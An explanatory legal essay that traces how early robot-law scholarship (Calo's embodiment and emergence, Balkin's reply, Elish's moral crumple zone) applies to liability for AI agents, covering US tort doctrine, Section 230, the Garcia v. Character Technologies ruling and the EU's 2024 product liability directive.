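# What Early Robot Law Anticipated About Today's AI Agents

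## What was robot law, and what is an AI agent?

Robot law is the branch of legal scholarship that deals with robots. It covers questions such as who pays when a robot injures somebody, whether the police may use one to enforce a traffic rule, and whether an army may let one choose its targets. Lawyers had written about intelligent machines before, but the field took shape around a yearly conference, We Robot, which first met in 2012 at the University of Miami School of Law. Most attendees were North American law professors, with some engineers, philosophers and soldiers, and they mainly discussed US law.

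AI agents came later. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that has access to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can act towards a goal as well as produce text. It is software and has no body. People have begun to hand agents their email, their money and parts of their jobs, so it is now a practical question whether the ideas that lawyers worked out for drones and driverless cars also fit agents.

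### We Robot and *Robot Law*

Three law professors founded the We Robot conference: Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa, and Ryan Calo, who soon afterwards taught at the University of Washington. Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has written up almost every meeting, says in netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026) that they wanted lawyers and engineers to think together early about the conflicts robots would bring. The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page credits only Froomkin, who chaired the first programme, with founding it.

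Froomkin had spent most of his career on Internet law, and he thought lawyers got involved too late. Engineers design a thing to make it work, he told NPR in a report that ran as KALW's *Keeping Robots In Line With The Law* (2014), and by the time the lawyers arrive "the standards are already baked". He hoped to be involved earlier with robots. In a March 2012 press release, which the robotics site Hizook (2012) reprinted in full, he predicted that early design changes would avoid some problems, that others might need a tweak in the law, and that in some cases what robots might do would simply conflict with policies people value. The release presented robots as the next Internet, except that they act on the material world and can hurt people. Froomkin compared a robot to "an iPhone with a corkscrew and a chainsaw attached".

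The first meeting took place on 21 and 22 April 2012. The programme of We Robot (2012) began with a paper by a lawyer and an engineer, Neil Richards and William Smart, on how the law should think about robots, and went on to automated law enforcement, physical injuries, legal protection for social robots, sex robots and autonomous weapons. The conference also developed an unusual format in which a discussant, instead of the author, presents each paper and comments on it. The authors then answer briefly, and the audience takes over the discussion.

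Froomkin, Calo and Kerr then edited a collection of papers, *Robot Law*, and launched it on 1 April 2016 at the fifth conference. In the *Media Advisory* (2016) for the launch, Calo called it "a perfect snapshot of the early days of an exciting new field". That was a fair description, since nine of the fourteen chapters listed on the publisher's page, Edward Elgar's *Robot Law*, had a forerunner on the 2012 programme. After an opening chapter, the book deals in turn with responsibility, the social and ethical meaning of robots, law enforcement and war. The chapters on liability concern only human responsibility, as Sousa e Silva (2016) observed in a review of *Robot Law*. Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen (2025) edited a second volume, *Robot Law: Volume II*.

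### What the authors meant by a robot

Calo (2015), *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. Cyberlaw is the law of the Internet. Its scholars had spent two decades identifying the qualities that set the Internet apart and asking which legal rules those qualities would disturb, and Calo set out to do the same for robots.

He began with a definition common among engineers, called "sense-think-act". A robot must take in information about its surroundings, process it, and act on those surroundings. A laptop with a camera can sense and process, but it does not act on the world. A remote-controlled car with a camera senses and moves, but the person with the controller does the thinking. Each part also comes in degrees. Human operators largely steered the Mars rover of the day, yet it might still reject a NASA command that would have sent it over a cliff.

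Calo found acting the hardest element to define, because a film or a flashing light also affects people. He tentatively proposed that a system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and that merely supplying readable information is not enough. A robot in the fullest sense therefore has a physical body and can exert force with it. But he allowed for borderline cases, such as an imaginary room with a projected human figure that could talk with visitors, and that had a line of credit and could order takeaway food. He thought it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts on the world. The room can buy things without having limbs, which is the closest his definition comes to the agents of the 2020s.

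Others in the field were stricter about what counts as a robot. Richards and Smart defined a robot as a constructed system that has both physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive, which excludes software without a body. Herbert Burkert quoted their definition in 2014 in Jotwell, a journal that publishes short reviews of legal scholarship.

After giving his definition, Calo described three qualities of robots. *Embodiment* means that a robot runs on software but is physically present and can do physical harm. He described robots as arguably the first technology to combine the free movement of data with the power to injure. *Emergence* is useful behaviour that nobody specified or could fully predict. Calo chose the word over "autonomy", which suggests that the machine decides or intends something. *Social valence* is people's tendency to respond to a machine as if it were a social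 being, which is so strong that soldiers have sometimes risked their own safety to save a military robot.

The fourth concept, the *moral crumple zone*, came slightly later and from a different discipline. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), then a researcher at the Data & Society institute in New York, drew on the history of accidents in complex automated systems. She used the phrase for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

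### When they wrote

The publication dates of these works are misleading because drafts circulated well before publication. Calo's article appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2015, but participants at We Robot (2014) had discussed a draft under another title on 5 April. In a blog post announcing that draft, *Robotics and the New Cyberlaw*, he acknowledged that he might have overstated the importance of robotics or misjudged its likely impact. The constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin published a reply, *The Path of Robotics Law*, in June 2015. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* opened the 2016 conference on 1 April, according to We Robot's page on the paper, and she posted a pre-print two days later. The journal version came out only in 2019. It begins with the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in March 2018, nearly two years after the conference.

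The main texts all appeared well after the public breakthrough of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, so it is inaccurate to call all this work "pre-deep-learning". The breakthrough came in the autumn of 2012, about six months after the first We Robot, when such a network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

The label does describe the machines these writers had in mind. Calo's examples are Predator drones, the da Vinci surgical robot, a robotic butler that tries to separate the halves of an Oreo, and early driverless cars. Elish's two main cases are the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, where the automation consisted of control systems and an autopilot. Nobody in this group was writing about a program that could read any web page and decide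 what to click. Calo called himself conservative about the technology. He expected robotics to advance mostly by solving known problems and cutting costs, and he found little in the literature to suggest that artificial intelligence would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future.

### How an AI agent works

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries or book a flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a person does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats this release as a turning point. It compares a language model to a copilot, which produces something useful when asked, and an agent to an autopilot, which receives a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with limited human involvement.

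The model inside an agent only takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. A layer of ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent. Suppose a traveller types, "Book me a refundable return flight from Boston to Chicago, leaving on 12 March, for under $400."

The surrounding program first assembles the *instructions*, which include the traveller's request and standing directions from the company that offers the service, such as to confirm before paying. The program adds a description of the available *tools*, such as a flight search, a browser and a payment form, and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with a request to search for flights from Boston to Chicago on 12 March. Because the model cannot run the search itself, the program checks the request against the agent's *permissions*, which are the limits on what the agent may open, change or spend,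 then runs the search and adds the results to the text.

Then the model reads the longer text and produces the next request. This *loop* continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the program stops it. On the second pass, the model may pick the cheapest fare, $310, which the airline sells as "flexible". On the third, it opens the fare conditions and finds that "flexible" means the traveller can change the date without a fee but cannot get a refund. So it returns to the list and finds a refundable fare at $385. It fills in the traveller's name and reaches the payment page, where the permissions require a human's approval. The traveller clicks "yes", the airline's site returns a booking number, and the model writes a short message confirming the booking. The program keeps a *log* of every request and result, so anyone can later check what happened.

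If the model had taken "flexible" to mean "refundable" at the third step and never opened the conditions, the traveller would have approved the wrong kind of ticket, and the final message would have looked much the same. The model, not a programmer, produced the sequence of steps as it went along, and it might produce a different sequence if the page layout or list of fares changed. Permissions also constrain the model more strictly than instructions do. If the surrounding software blocks any payment above $400, the model cannot make one through that tool, whatever text it produces. An instruction to buy only refundable tickets is part of the text the model receives, and the model usually follows it, but not always.

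Several parties may be involved in such a booking. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* offers it in a service, and the *user* gives it tasks. A travel company might rent its model from a developer, or one firm might be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was with Operator.

Booking a flight is a small task for an agent in late 2026. Agents now write and test software on assignments that would take an experienced programmer a full day or longer, and companies run many of them at once. Kolt's business examples range from managing a whole sales pipeline to interviewing customers for feedback. He also considers a much less specific instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He asks what limits such an instruction implies when the user has not stated any, and who should be liable if carrying it out causes harm.

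### The legal terms

The earlier and later lawyers answer that last question with the same small set of rules. Most belong to tort law, which lets a person who suffers a wrong sue for compensation even without a contract. Two examples will help explain these rules. In the first, a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. In the second, a software travel agent buys a ticket that the traveller cannot return.

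*Negligence* is carelessness that harms someone the defendant owed a duty of care. The pedestrian would have to prove that the robot's maker or operator took less care than a reasonable firm would have, perhaps by skipping a brake test, and that this failure caused her injury.

Much then depends on *foreseeability*, the legal test of whether a defendant could reasonably have expected the kind of harm that occurred. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact accident. A firm that sends robots along pavements can expect that one may hit a pedestrian, even if it cannot predict which robot or which pedestrian. The test is harder to apply when a machine does something nobody designed it to do. Balkin described this difficulty in terms of the many potential defendants, among them the owner, operator, retailer, hardware designer and programmers. All of them can foresee that a new technology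 will injure someone at some point, but perhaps none of them can foresee how and when.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, generally has to pay for the injuries it inflicts, even if the cage was well built. Balkin saw strict liability as the traditional way to avoid the problem of foreseeability, but he worried that it might stifle a young industry and might not suit criminal law.

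The form of it that matters most for machines is *product liability*, the body of rules on harm from defective products. In the United States, a person injured by a defective product can generally recover from a commercial seller without proving negligence. Foreseeability still matters, however, because when a claimant challenges a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. According to Sousa e Silva, Curtis Karnow's chapter of the 2016 book treated foreseeability as central to both negligence and strict liability, and concluded that tort law would be very difficult to apply to robots that learn for themselves. Product liability also depends on what counts as a product. Calo noted that courts had generally limited the word to tangible things, so an encyclopedia that misidentifies poisonous mushrooms is not legally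 a defective product. He left open whether the same would hold for the software in robots.

The traveller also faces the *economic loss rule*, which bars most negligence and product claims for purely financial loss and leaves the parties to their contract. American courts applied the rule to computers early on, and Calo cites a decision that refused compensation for lost data. The rule has exceptions, which vary by state, but someone who has lost $310 and suffered no injury or property damage will usually have to rely on the terms of service. The rule does not cover physical harm, so it does not affect the pedestrian with the broken wrist.

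*Agency law*, which predates computers, governs relationships in which one person acts for another. The *principal* is the person the agent acts for. If a company authorises a buyer to purchase steel, the company is bound by the buyer's contracts, and the buyer owes it loyalty and must stay within its instructions. The standard American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which Kolt quotes, requires the principal to agree that the agent will act for them and under their control, and the agent to agree to do so. Both must be persons in law. A language model with a browser is not, so calling it an "AI agent" does not by itself make the traveller a principal. Kolt still turns to agency law for guidance because it has long dealt with how much discretion an agent has, what the agent must disclose, and whether the agent may pass the work on to someone else.

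## Does a machine need a body to do harm that the law will count?

The pedestrian with the broken wrist can sue in tort, but the traveller with the useless ticket usually cannot. Calo based embodiment, the first of his three qualities, on this difference. He argued that American law had long protected software makers from liability for most of the losses their products caused, and could do so because those losses were informational. Robots run on software but can also injure people, so he expected this protection to break down.

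### How the law protected software

Early personal computers crashed often, and a single machine might run programs from many firms, so it was hard to tell whose mistake had caused a loss. According to Calo, judges kept most of these losses out of tort law. They applied the economic loss rule, as a federal appeals court did in *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994) when it refused compensation for lost data. In insurance disputes, they classed such losses as intangible, which limited what policyholders could claim. They also strictly enforced software warranties, which usually limit what the seller owes. Users came to accept this, and Calo remarked that someone who lost a manuscript when Word froze would probably not even think of suing Microsoft.

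Judges were not always so lenient. In *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison* (1977), which Calo mentioned in a footnote, a New York court held an electricity company liable for wrongly cutting off a customer's service, even though the mistake involved a computer.

In 1996 Congress added its own protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If one Facebook user defrauds another, the victim can sue the fraudster but generally not Facebook. Part of the reasoning was that a platform liable for every post would have to police everything its users wrote.

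The last protection was the view that information is not a product. The mushroom encyclopedia is one example. In another example, from Calo, a guidebook recommends a beach and a shark bites a swimmer there. The swimmer has no product liability claim against the publisher, however bad the advice.

Calo conceded that robots are not the first objects to hurt people, since the earliest tort cases concerned injuries caused by objects. But a robot, unlike a bullet, is programmed, he argued. Two physically identical robots can behave very differently because of a small difference in their code, which may come from a corporate laboratory or a teenager's bedroom. A robot's behaviour is therefore at least as hard to anticipate as a computer's, which was the original reason for limiting software makers' liability. But the legal means of limiting it no longer work. The economic loss rule does not apply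 to physical harm, and courts had already allowed tort claims where faulty software injured somebody. Congress would also find it hard to pass a Section 230 for robots, because free speech has little to do with physical injury, which, unlike bad speech, can't be remedied with more of the same.

He concluded that the existing compromises would "plausibly unwind in the coming decades". He had reservations about this because he thought robotics needed outside programmers and open platforms as much as the Internet had.

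He also saw that the old rules might not cover some people injured by the new machines. Suppose somebody buys a design for a toothbrush, prints it at home on a 3D printer, and cuts their gums on it. They bought only the designer's file, which a court may regard as information. Although the injury is physical, there may be no product in the legal sense and so no strict liability.

In 2012 the engineer William Smart told the first We Robot meeting, "My iPad can't stab me in my bed," according to Grossman's column *Deception* (2018). She quoted him because Mark Lemley, a co-chair of the 2018 conference, kept asking the participants why robots were different. Her own answer was that robots pose a physical risk and that people have a deep-seated fear of things that move by themselves.

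### Informing and acting

Smart's iPad also illustrates the distinction Calo's definition of a robot makes between informing and acting, which means changing the surroundings directly. Calo expected courts to face this distinction more and more often. He gave the example of cars that detect when the driver is drifting out of lane. Some only sound an alarm, while others make the steering wheel resist.

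Calo knew that the line between information and physical action was blurred. Flashing lights can cause epileptic seizures, and speaking can itself be an act, as when someone agrees to a contract aloud. One of his colleagues dropped and broke a phone in fright when an exterminator's advertisement sent a virtual spider running across the screen. Calo compared this to shouting "snake" on a hiking trail to scare someone, which can make the shouter liable if the victim jumps and is hurt.

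His hardest case was a room with a projected figure and a line of credit, and he counted the room as acting on the world. An AI agent with a payment card is much the same, except that it has no projected figure.

The flight-booking agent described earlier finds a fare and fills in the form, and the traveller clicks "yes". One could say that the agent only informs the traveller, who then acts. If the deployer removes the approval step, the agent submits the payment, the airline takes $310, and one fewer seat is on sale, all before any human has read anything. By Calo's test, the agent has now acted. The model produces text in both versions, and only the permissions differ. A deployer can therefore quickly change whether an agent meets the test, in either direction, by changing a setting.

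Whether an AI agent has a body depends partly on what its deployer connects it to. If the deployer connects it to an electric lock or an oven, the agent can do physical harm with equipment that belongs to someone else. Calo treated the body as part of what makes something a robot, but for an agent it is one more tool.

Calo mostly treated acting on the world and causing physical injury together, but an agent with a payment card can do the first without the second. His definition of acting is wide enough to include an unauthorised purchase, while his explanation of why acting would disturb the law depends on physical injury. When an agent wastes its user's money, it causes the kind of loss that tort law has usually left to contract.

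In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide who acts when an AI agent does something. The case involved the federal law against hacking, which penalises unauthorised access to computers. The judges said that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" in the legal sense, according to a report on Techdirt's *negligence* page by Mike Masnick, who runs a technology policy blog. Masnick thought the difficult part would be working out which person. The ruling counts the agent's conduct as somebody's act, even though it consists entirely of software sending messages to other software.

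### Balkin's objection

Balkin thought Calo had identified a real problem but misdescribed its source. He pointed out that computers have always had bodies, including the huge IBM mainframes of the past, and that a laptop can break a toe if it falls on one. But Calo was worried about harm that results from a machine's programming as it responds to its surroundings. That concern does not depend on the machine's body, because programs that interact with the world can cause physical, emotional or financial harm in the same way.

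Balkin argued that physical injury stands out to lawyers because of earlier legal decisions. Judges had adapted tort law to limit liability for financial losses from digital technology, and Congress had given online services immunities for harmful communication and copyright infringement. That left physical injury as the harm for which someone might still have to pay, so a lawyer looking at robots in 2015 first noticed the parts that could injure people, such as arms and wheels. If judges in the 1990s had treated deleted data as damaged property, robots would have seemed less novel.

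Balkin also thought that the emphasis on bodies might lead lawyers to overlook important harms. His example was a smart home that sets the temperature, orders the groceries and briefs its owner on the day ahead, and so has physical, economic and social effects at once. His most serious case was automated trading, where programs that destabilise a securities market can do catastrophic damage without touching anybody. He drew no sharp distinction between robots and what he was already calling "AI agents", and he expected the boundary to blur.

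Balkin's essay came later, but Calo had a reasonable defence because he was predicting what courts would do, and courts start from existing doctrine. As Balkin acknowledged, Calo's account of embodiment traced the importance of physical harm to the economic loss rule and Section 230. The two differ more over what to expect next. If Calo was right, liability should have expanded mainly where software acquired a body. On Balkin's view, trouble may arise wherever programs interact with people, and the physical boundary is a legal choice that courts or legislatures could revise.

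### Whether a chatbot app is a product

The best-known American test involved a machine with no body. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech and that the app was not a product.

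When Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025, she had little direct authority on the second argument. The statement of product liability law that Florida follows does not define "product", and its examples are all tangible: a car, a water heater, a chair. Courts elsewhere had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, and had rejected product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over Dungeons & Dragons books. They had split over social media. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state found that alleged defects in how such platforms function could support a product liability claim.

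Conway relied particularly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a car claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the complaint concerned a defect in the app and not any idea it conveyed. Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design choices, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

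She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

The ruling partly supports both Calo and Balkin. Because the injury was a death, the economic loss rule did not apply, and Calo was right that bodily harm would open the way to claims against software. But no machine touched the boy, and the judge let a product claim proceed over a program that only produced text, which put it on the informing side of Calo's line. Conway's distinction between design and expression serves much of the purpose that embodiment served for Calo, and it may prove just as hard to apply. When a chatbot stutters or types "uhm", the mannerism is both a design choice and part of what it says.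 An agent would often be an easier case. If it deletes a folder, the owner is complaining about the deletion, and nobody needs to ask what idea the deletion expressed.

The ruling has limited authority because it came from one trial judge, binds no other court, and was made at an early stage, when the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Conway also dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) noted. The law professor Eric Goldman warned on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases would end.

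JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement "in principle" covered several suits. No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

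### Section 230 when a model writes the text

Section 230 was not one of the defendants' two main arguments in *Garcia*, perhaps because it protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides. When a language model composes a sentence, it is hard to say who else provided it. A company might point to the user who wrote the prompt or to the websites the model drew on, but neither answer fits well. Garcia alleged that even when users designed their own Character.AI characters, the characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

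As of late 2026, no American ruling appears to settle whether Section 230 covers generated output. German law has no Section 230, and the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the pages it linked to. The court held that the summary was Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for it. Glyn Moody described the case in July 2026 on Techdirt's *liability* page.

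American courts have made Section 230 less useful even for the social media companies it plainly covers. In *California v. Meta*, decided on 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. If a trial judge rejects the defence, the company therefore cannot appeal at once and may have to fight the whole case first. Cope (2026) criticised the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because it will make lawsuits over users' speech longer and more expensive. Masnick agreed on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the law's main benefit had been getting weak cases dismissed early.

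In another dispute, Meta has used Section 230 to challenge a verdict that it and Google harmed a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported that Meta argued she was addicted to content that third parties had posted, not to the platforms themselves. A chatbot developer would have difficulty making that argument because its own model writes the content.

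Agents are further still from what Congress had in mind in 1996. The statute prevents a court from treating a service as a publisher or speaker. Someone who sues because their agent paid the wrong merchant or wiped a disk is not asking a court to do that. The statute might still protect the service when an agent repeats another person's words, for instance by copying a seller's false description into a list of recommendations. Calo said that Congress would struggle to extend this immunity to robots because they cause physical harm and do not involve speech. Most of what agents do causes no physical harm, but the absence of speech may be enough to make the immunity hard to extend to them.

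### The European directive

European Union legislators deliberately revised the boundary in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products, so the directive will not cover most of the agents that people were using in 2026 unless a later version counts as a new product.

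The definition of a product in Article 4 includes software. Recital 13, an explanatory note preceding the articles, covers software whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and mentions AI systems by name. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops the software or sells it under its own brand, which could make both the developer and the deployer of an agent liable. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

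Liability does not depend on fault. The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court will presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. It must also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, and it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. Article 15 of the European Union directive bars the manufacturer from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, a practice American software companies have relied on for decades.

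Article 6 lists three kinds of damage that count. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for companion chatbots. The second is damage to property, with some exceptions. The third, which is new, is the destruction or corruption of data. The directive thus covers lost files, which the appeals court in *Transport Corporation* declined to do. It also deals with Calo's toothbrush, because a file with instructions for a 3D printer now counts as a product itself.

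None of this requires a body, and on that point the European legislators agreed with Balkin. But they kept the distinction between informing and acting. According to recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", whereas information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. An e-book that misidentifies a poisonous mushroom therefore remains outside the directive. A phone app that makes the same mistake from a photograph is harder to classify, because the app is software but the harm comes from believing its answer. Courts will have to decide the same question about chatbots. A claimant has a stronger case when an agent deletes files by itself.

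Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a company whose agent destroys its customer records cannot. Recital 24 also excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination when no other harm accompanies them. Other national rules, such as contract law, may cover these.

A separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have made some of those other claims easier. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for liability rules to return, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quoted the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Even to argue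 for software liability, she used the example of a physical object that can burn down a house.

### The camera and the photographs

One customer's losses can show how far the two systems still depend on a body. Suppose a delivery robot runs into her on her doorstep and smashes her $900 camera. The following week, she asks a software agent to free up space on her computer, and it erases her only copy of twenty years of family photographs. A specialist firm quotes $1,500 to recover what it can.

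In the United States, the camera is the straightforward part of her claim. It is physical property and not part of the robot, so the economic loss rule does not block her from suing over it. If the delivery company was careless, she can sue it for negligence. If a defect in the robot caused the collision, she may also have a product liability claim against the manufacturer. In Florida, for example, buyers can bring that claim, and so can bystanders whom the manufacturer could expect its product to injure.

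The photographs are worth more to her, but her claim for them is much weaker. She must first persuade a court that the agent is a product. *Garcia* helps, because her complaint is about what the software did, not an idea it expressed. But *Garcia* concerned a death, and she lost data. A court that follows *Transport Corporation* will probably apply the economic loss rule and limit her to a claim under her contract with the deployer. If the contract limits her to a refund of her subscription, that may be all she recovers.

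Changing one fact shows how much the result depends on doctrine. If the robot had also crushed an external hard drive containing the photographs, she would have suffered damage to physical property. She could claim for the drive and could at least argue that the loss of the photographs followed from that damage. The photographs and the recovery firm's bill would be the same, but she would have a better case because the robot had damaged a physical object, which is very much what Balkin meant.

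Under the directive she can claim for the camera as damaged property and for the archive as destroyed data, provided that both machines came onto the market after the new rules began. She can seek the $1,500 for the archive, and the deployer cannot use its terms to prevent this. Whether she gets anything for the sentimental value depends on national law. She must still show a defect. Deleting the only copy of a family archive to free up space looks like an obvious malfunction, but the deployer may reply that the agent did what she asked. If she carelessly approved the deletion, a court may reduce her compensation. If she had kept a free back-up, she would normally have no material loss to claim for the archive.

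Now suppose that she also sells a few wedding pictures each year and kept them in the same archive. The directive still covers the camera, because it excludes property only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes. Although the directive was written with software in mind, it protects data less than physical objects. Recital 22 rules out compensation for data used for professional purposes, "even if not exclusively so", to reduce the risk of too much litigation. She can therefore recover for the camera but probably not for the wedding pictures, and the deployer may argue that the family photographs stored with them are excluded too.

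The directive also does nothing for the traveller with the useless ticket, who has lost only money. Agents that shop, book and pay will probably cause many such losses. Neither Calo's prediction nor the European reform has changed the starting point for dealing with them, which is the contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers who give an agent their login details that they would have to bear any losses themselves.

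## Can anyone be held to have foreseen what an unpredictable system does?

A claimant whose loss counts in law still has to connect it to somebody's conduct. Suppose a delivery robot runs safely for a year, then mounts a doorstep and smashes a camera. Its maker may argue that nobody intended or could have expected this. Calo thought such arguments would become more common, and would sometimes be true, because engineers were deliberately building machines whose behaviour they could not fully predict. He discussed the problem under emergence, the second of his three qualities.

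### What Calo meant by emergence

Calo borrowed the idea of "emergence" from the science writer Steven Johnson, who used the word for complex and useful behaviour that arises from simple low-level rules. In an ant colony, the standard example, each ant follows a few simple rules and has no plan, yet together the ants carry out tasks that look intelligent. Engineers want the same effect in machines because it saves them from writing code for every situation. They can set a goal and train the system to reach it, and the system may find a solution that no human would have thought of. Gillette reportedly got a patentable toothbrush design by feeding some parameters into a program called the Creativity Machine.

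AI agents fit this description better than most of the robots of 2015 did. The flight-booking agent opened the fare conditions and found that "flexible" did not mean refundable, a step no programmer had written for it. The comparison with ants is imperfect because a biologist can state the rules an ant follows, but nobody can yet read the billions of numbers set during a language model's training well enough to predict what the model will do on an unfamiliar web page.

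Calo avoided the word "autonomy" because, he wrote, "little is gained, and much is arguably lost" by pretending that the robots of his day had anything like intent. Some writers on software agents were willing to treat programs as if they did. The choice of word could matter in court because tort law sometimes excuses a defendant when another person's free decision comes between the defendant's act and the harm. Calling a robot "autonomous" suggests that it made such a decision, while calling it "emergent" still treats it as a thing that somebody built and put to use.

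Calo was writing about robots, but many of his examples of emergence were software. One was a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random items on Amazon. Calo asked who would be responsible if it bought Nazi memorabilia in France, where selling it is illegal. Another was the comedian Stephen Colbert's Twitter account mocking Fox News. It inserted the names of Fox personalities into Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and one tweet appeared to accuse a news anchor of vomiting up a communion wafer. Followers knew it was satire, but a person who made the same claim in earnest might face a defamation suit. Calo thought the law would have to choose between holding someone responsible for a statement she never specifically intended and leaving the anchor without a remedy.

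He also mentioned two cases in which programs reacted to one another. The first was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In the second, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book on Amazon to $23.6 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who followed the listings in 2011, worked out the programs' rules. One set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because its owner had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by roughly 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Each rule made sense alone, but the combination, which neither seller had designed, produced an absurd price.

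### The doctrines under strain

A negligence claimant must prove carelessness and *proximate cause*, a close enough legal link between the carelessness and the injury. That link depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. Calo pointed out that foreseeability matters even under strict liability, so dropping the need to prove fault would not fully solve the problem. When many emergent systems interact, he wrote, useful technology will sometimes "legitimately surprise all involved". He suggested that courts might then need a different test. Tort law could borrow from environmental and financial regulation, which tries to keep risk tolerable without having to trace each loss to someone who should have foreseen it.

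Curtis Karnow, a California judge, was at least as pessimistic about robots that learn for themselves. He explained his doubts in a We Robot paper on tort law and embodied machine intelligence, which became his chapter of *Robot Law*. Calo cites a 1996 article in which Karnow had already collected evidence that nobody can test a program thoroughly.

Unlike a robot that keeps learning on its own, an AI agent usually runs on a model that stays the same until the developer releases an update, though the agent may store notes about its user. This helps claimants, because the developer can run the same model through thousands of trial tasks before selling it. Testing can't cover every web page, as Karnow would have pointed out, but it can show what sorts of mistake the model makes and roughly how often.

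Criminal liability usually depends on what the defendant intended or knew. An owner who sends an emergent robot to deliver a parcel has no guilty mind if it unexpectedly injures somebody on the way. Calo suggested that legislatures might respond by creating a misdemeanour comparable to harbouring or obstruction. It would punish a person for deploying a technology physically capable of causing a specific harm, if that harm then occurred. A conviction would recognise the victim's injury, and the threat of one might discourage people from using dangerous machines without good reason.

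American criminal law mostly avoids strict liability, except for minor infractions and a few sensitive subjects, because strict liability punishes people who did not know they were doing anything wrong. Calo's offence is open to the same objection. It would also miss most AI agents, such as a program that empties a bank account, because he limited it to technology that can do physical harm.

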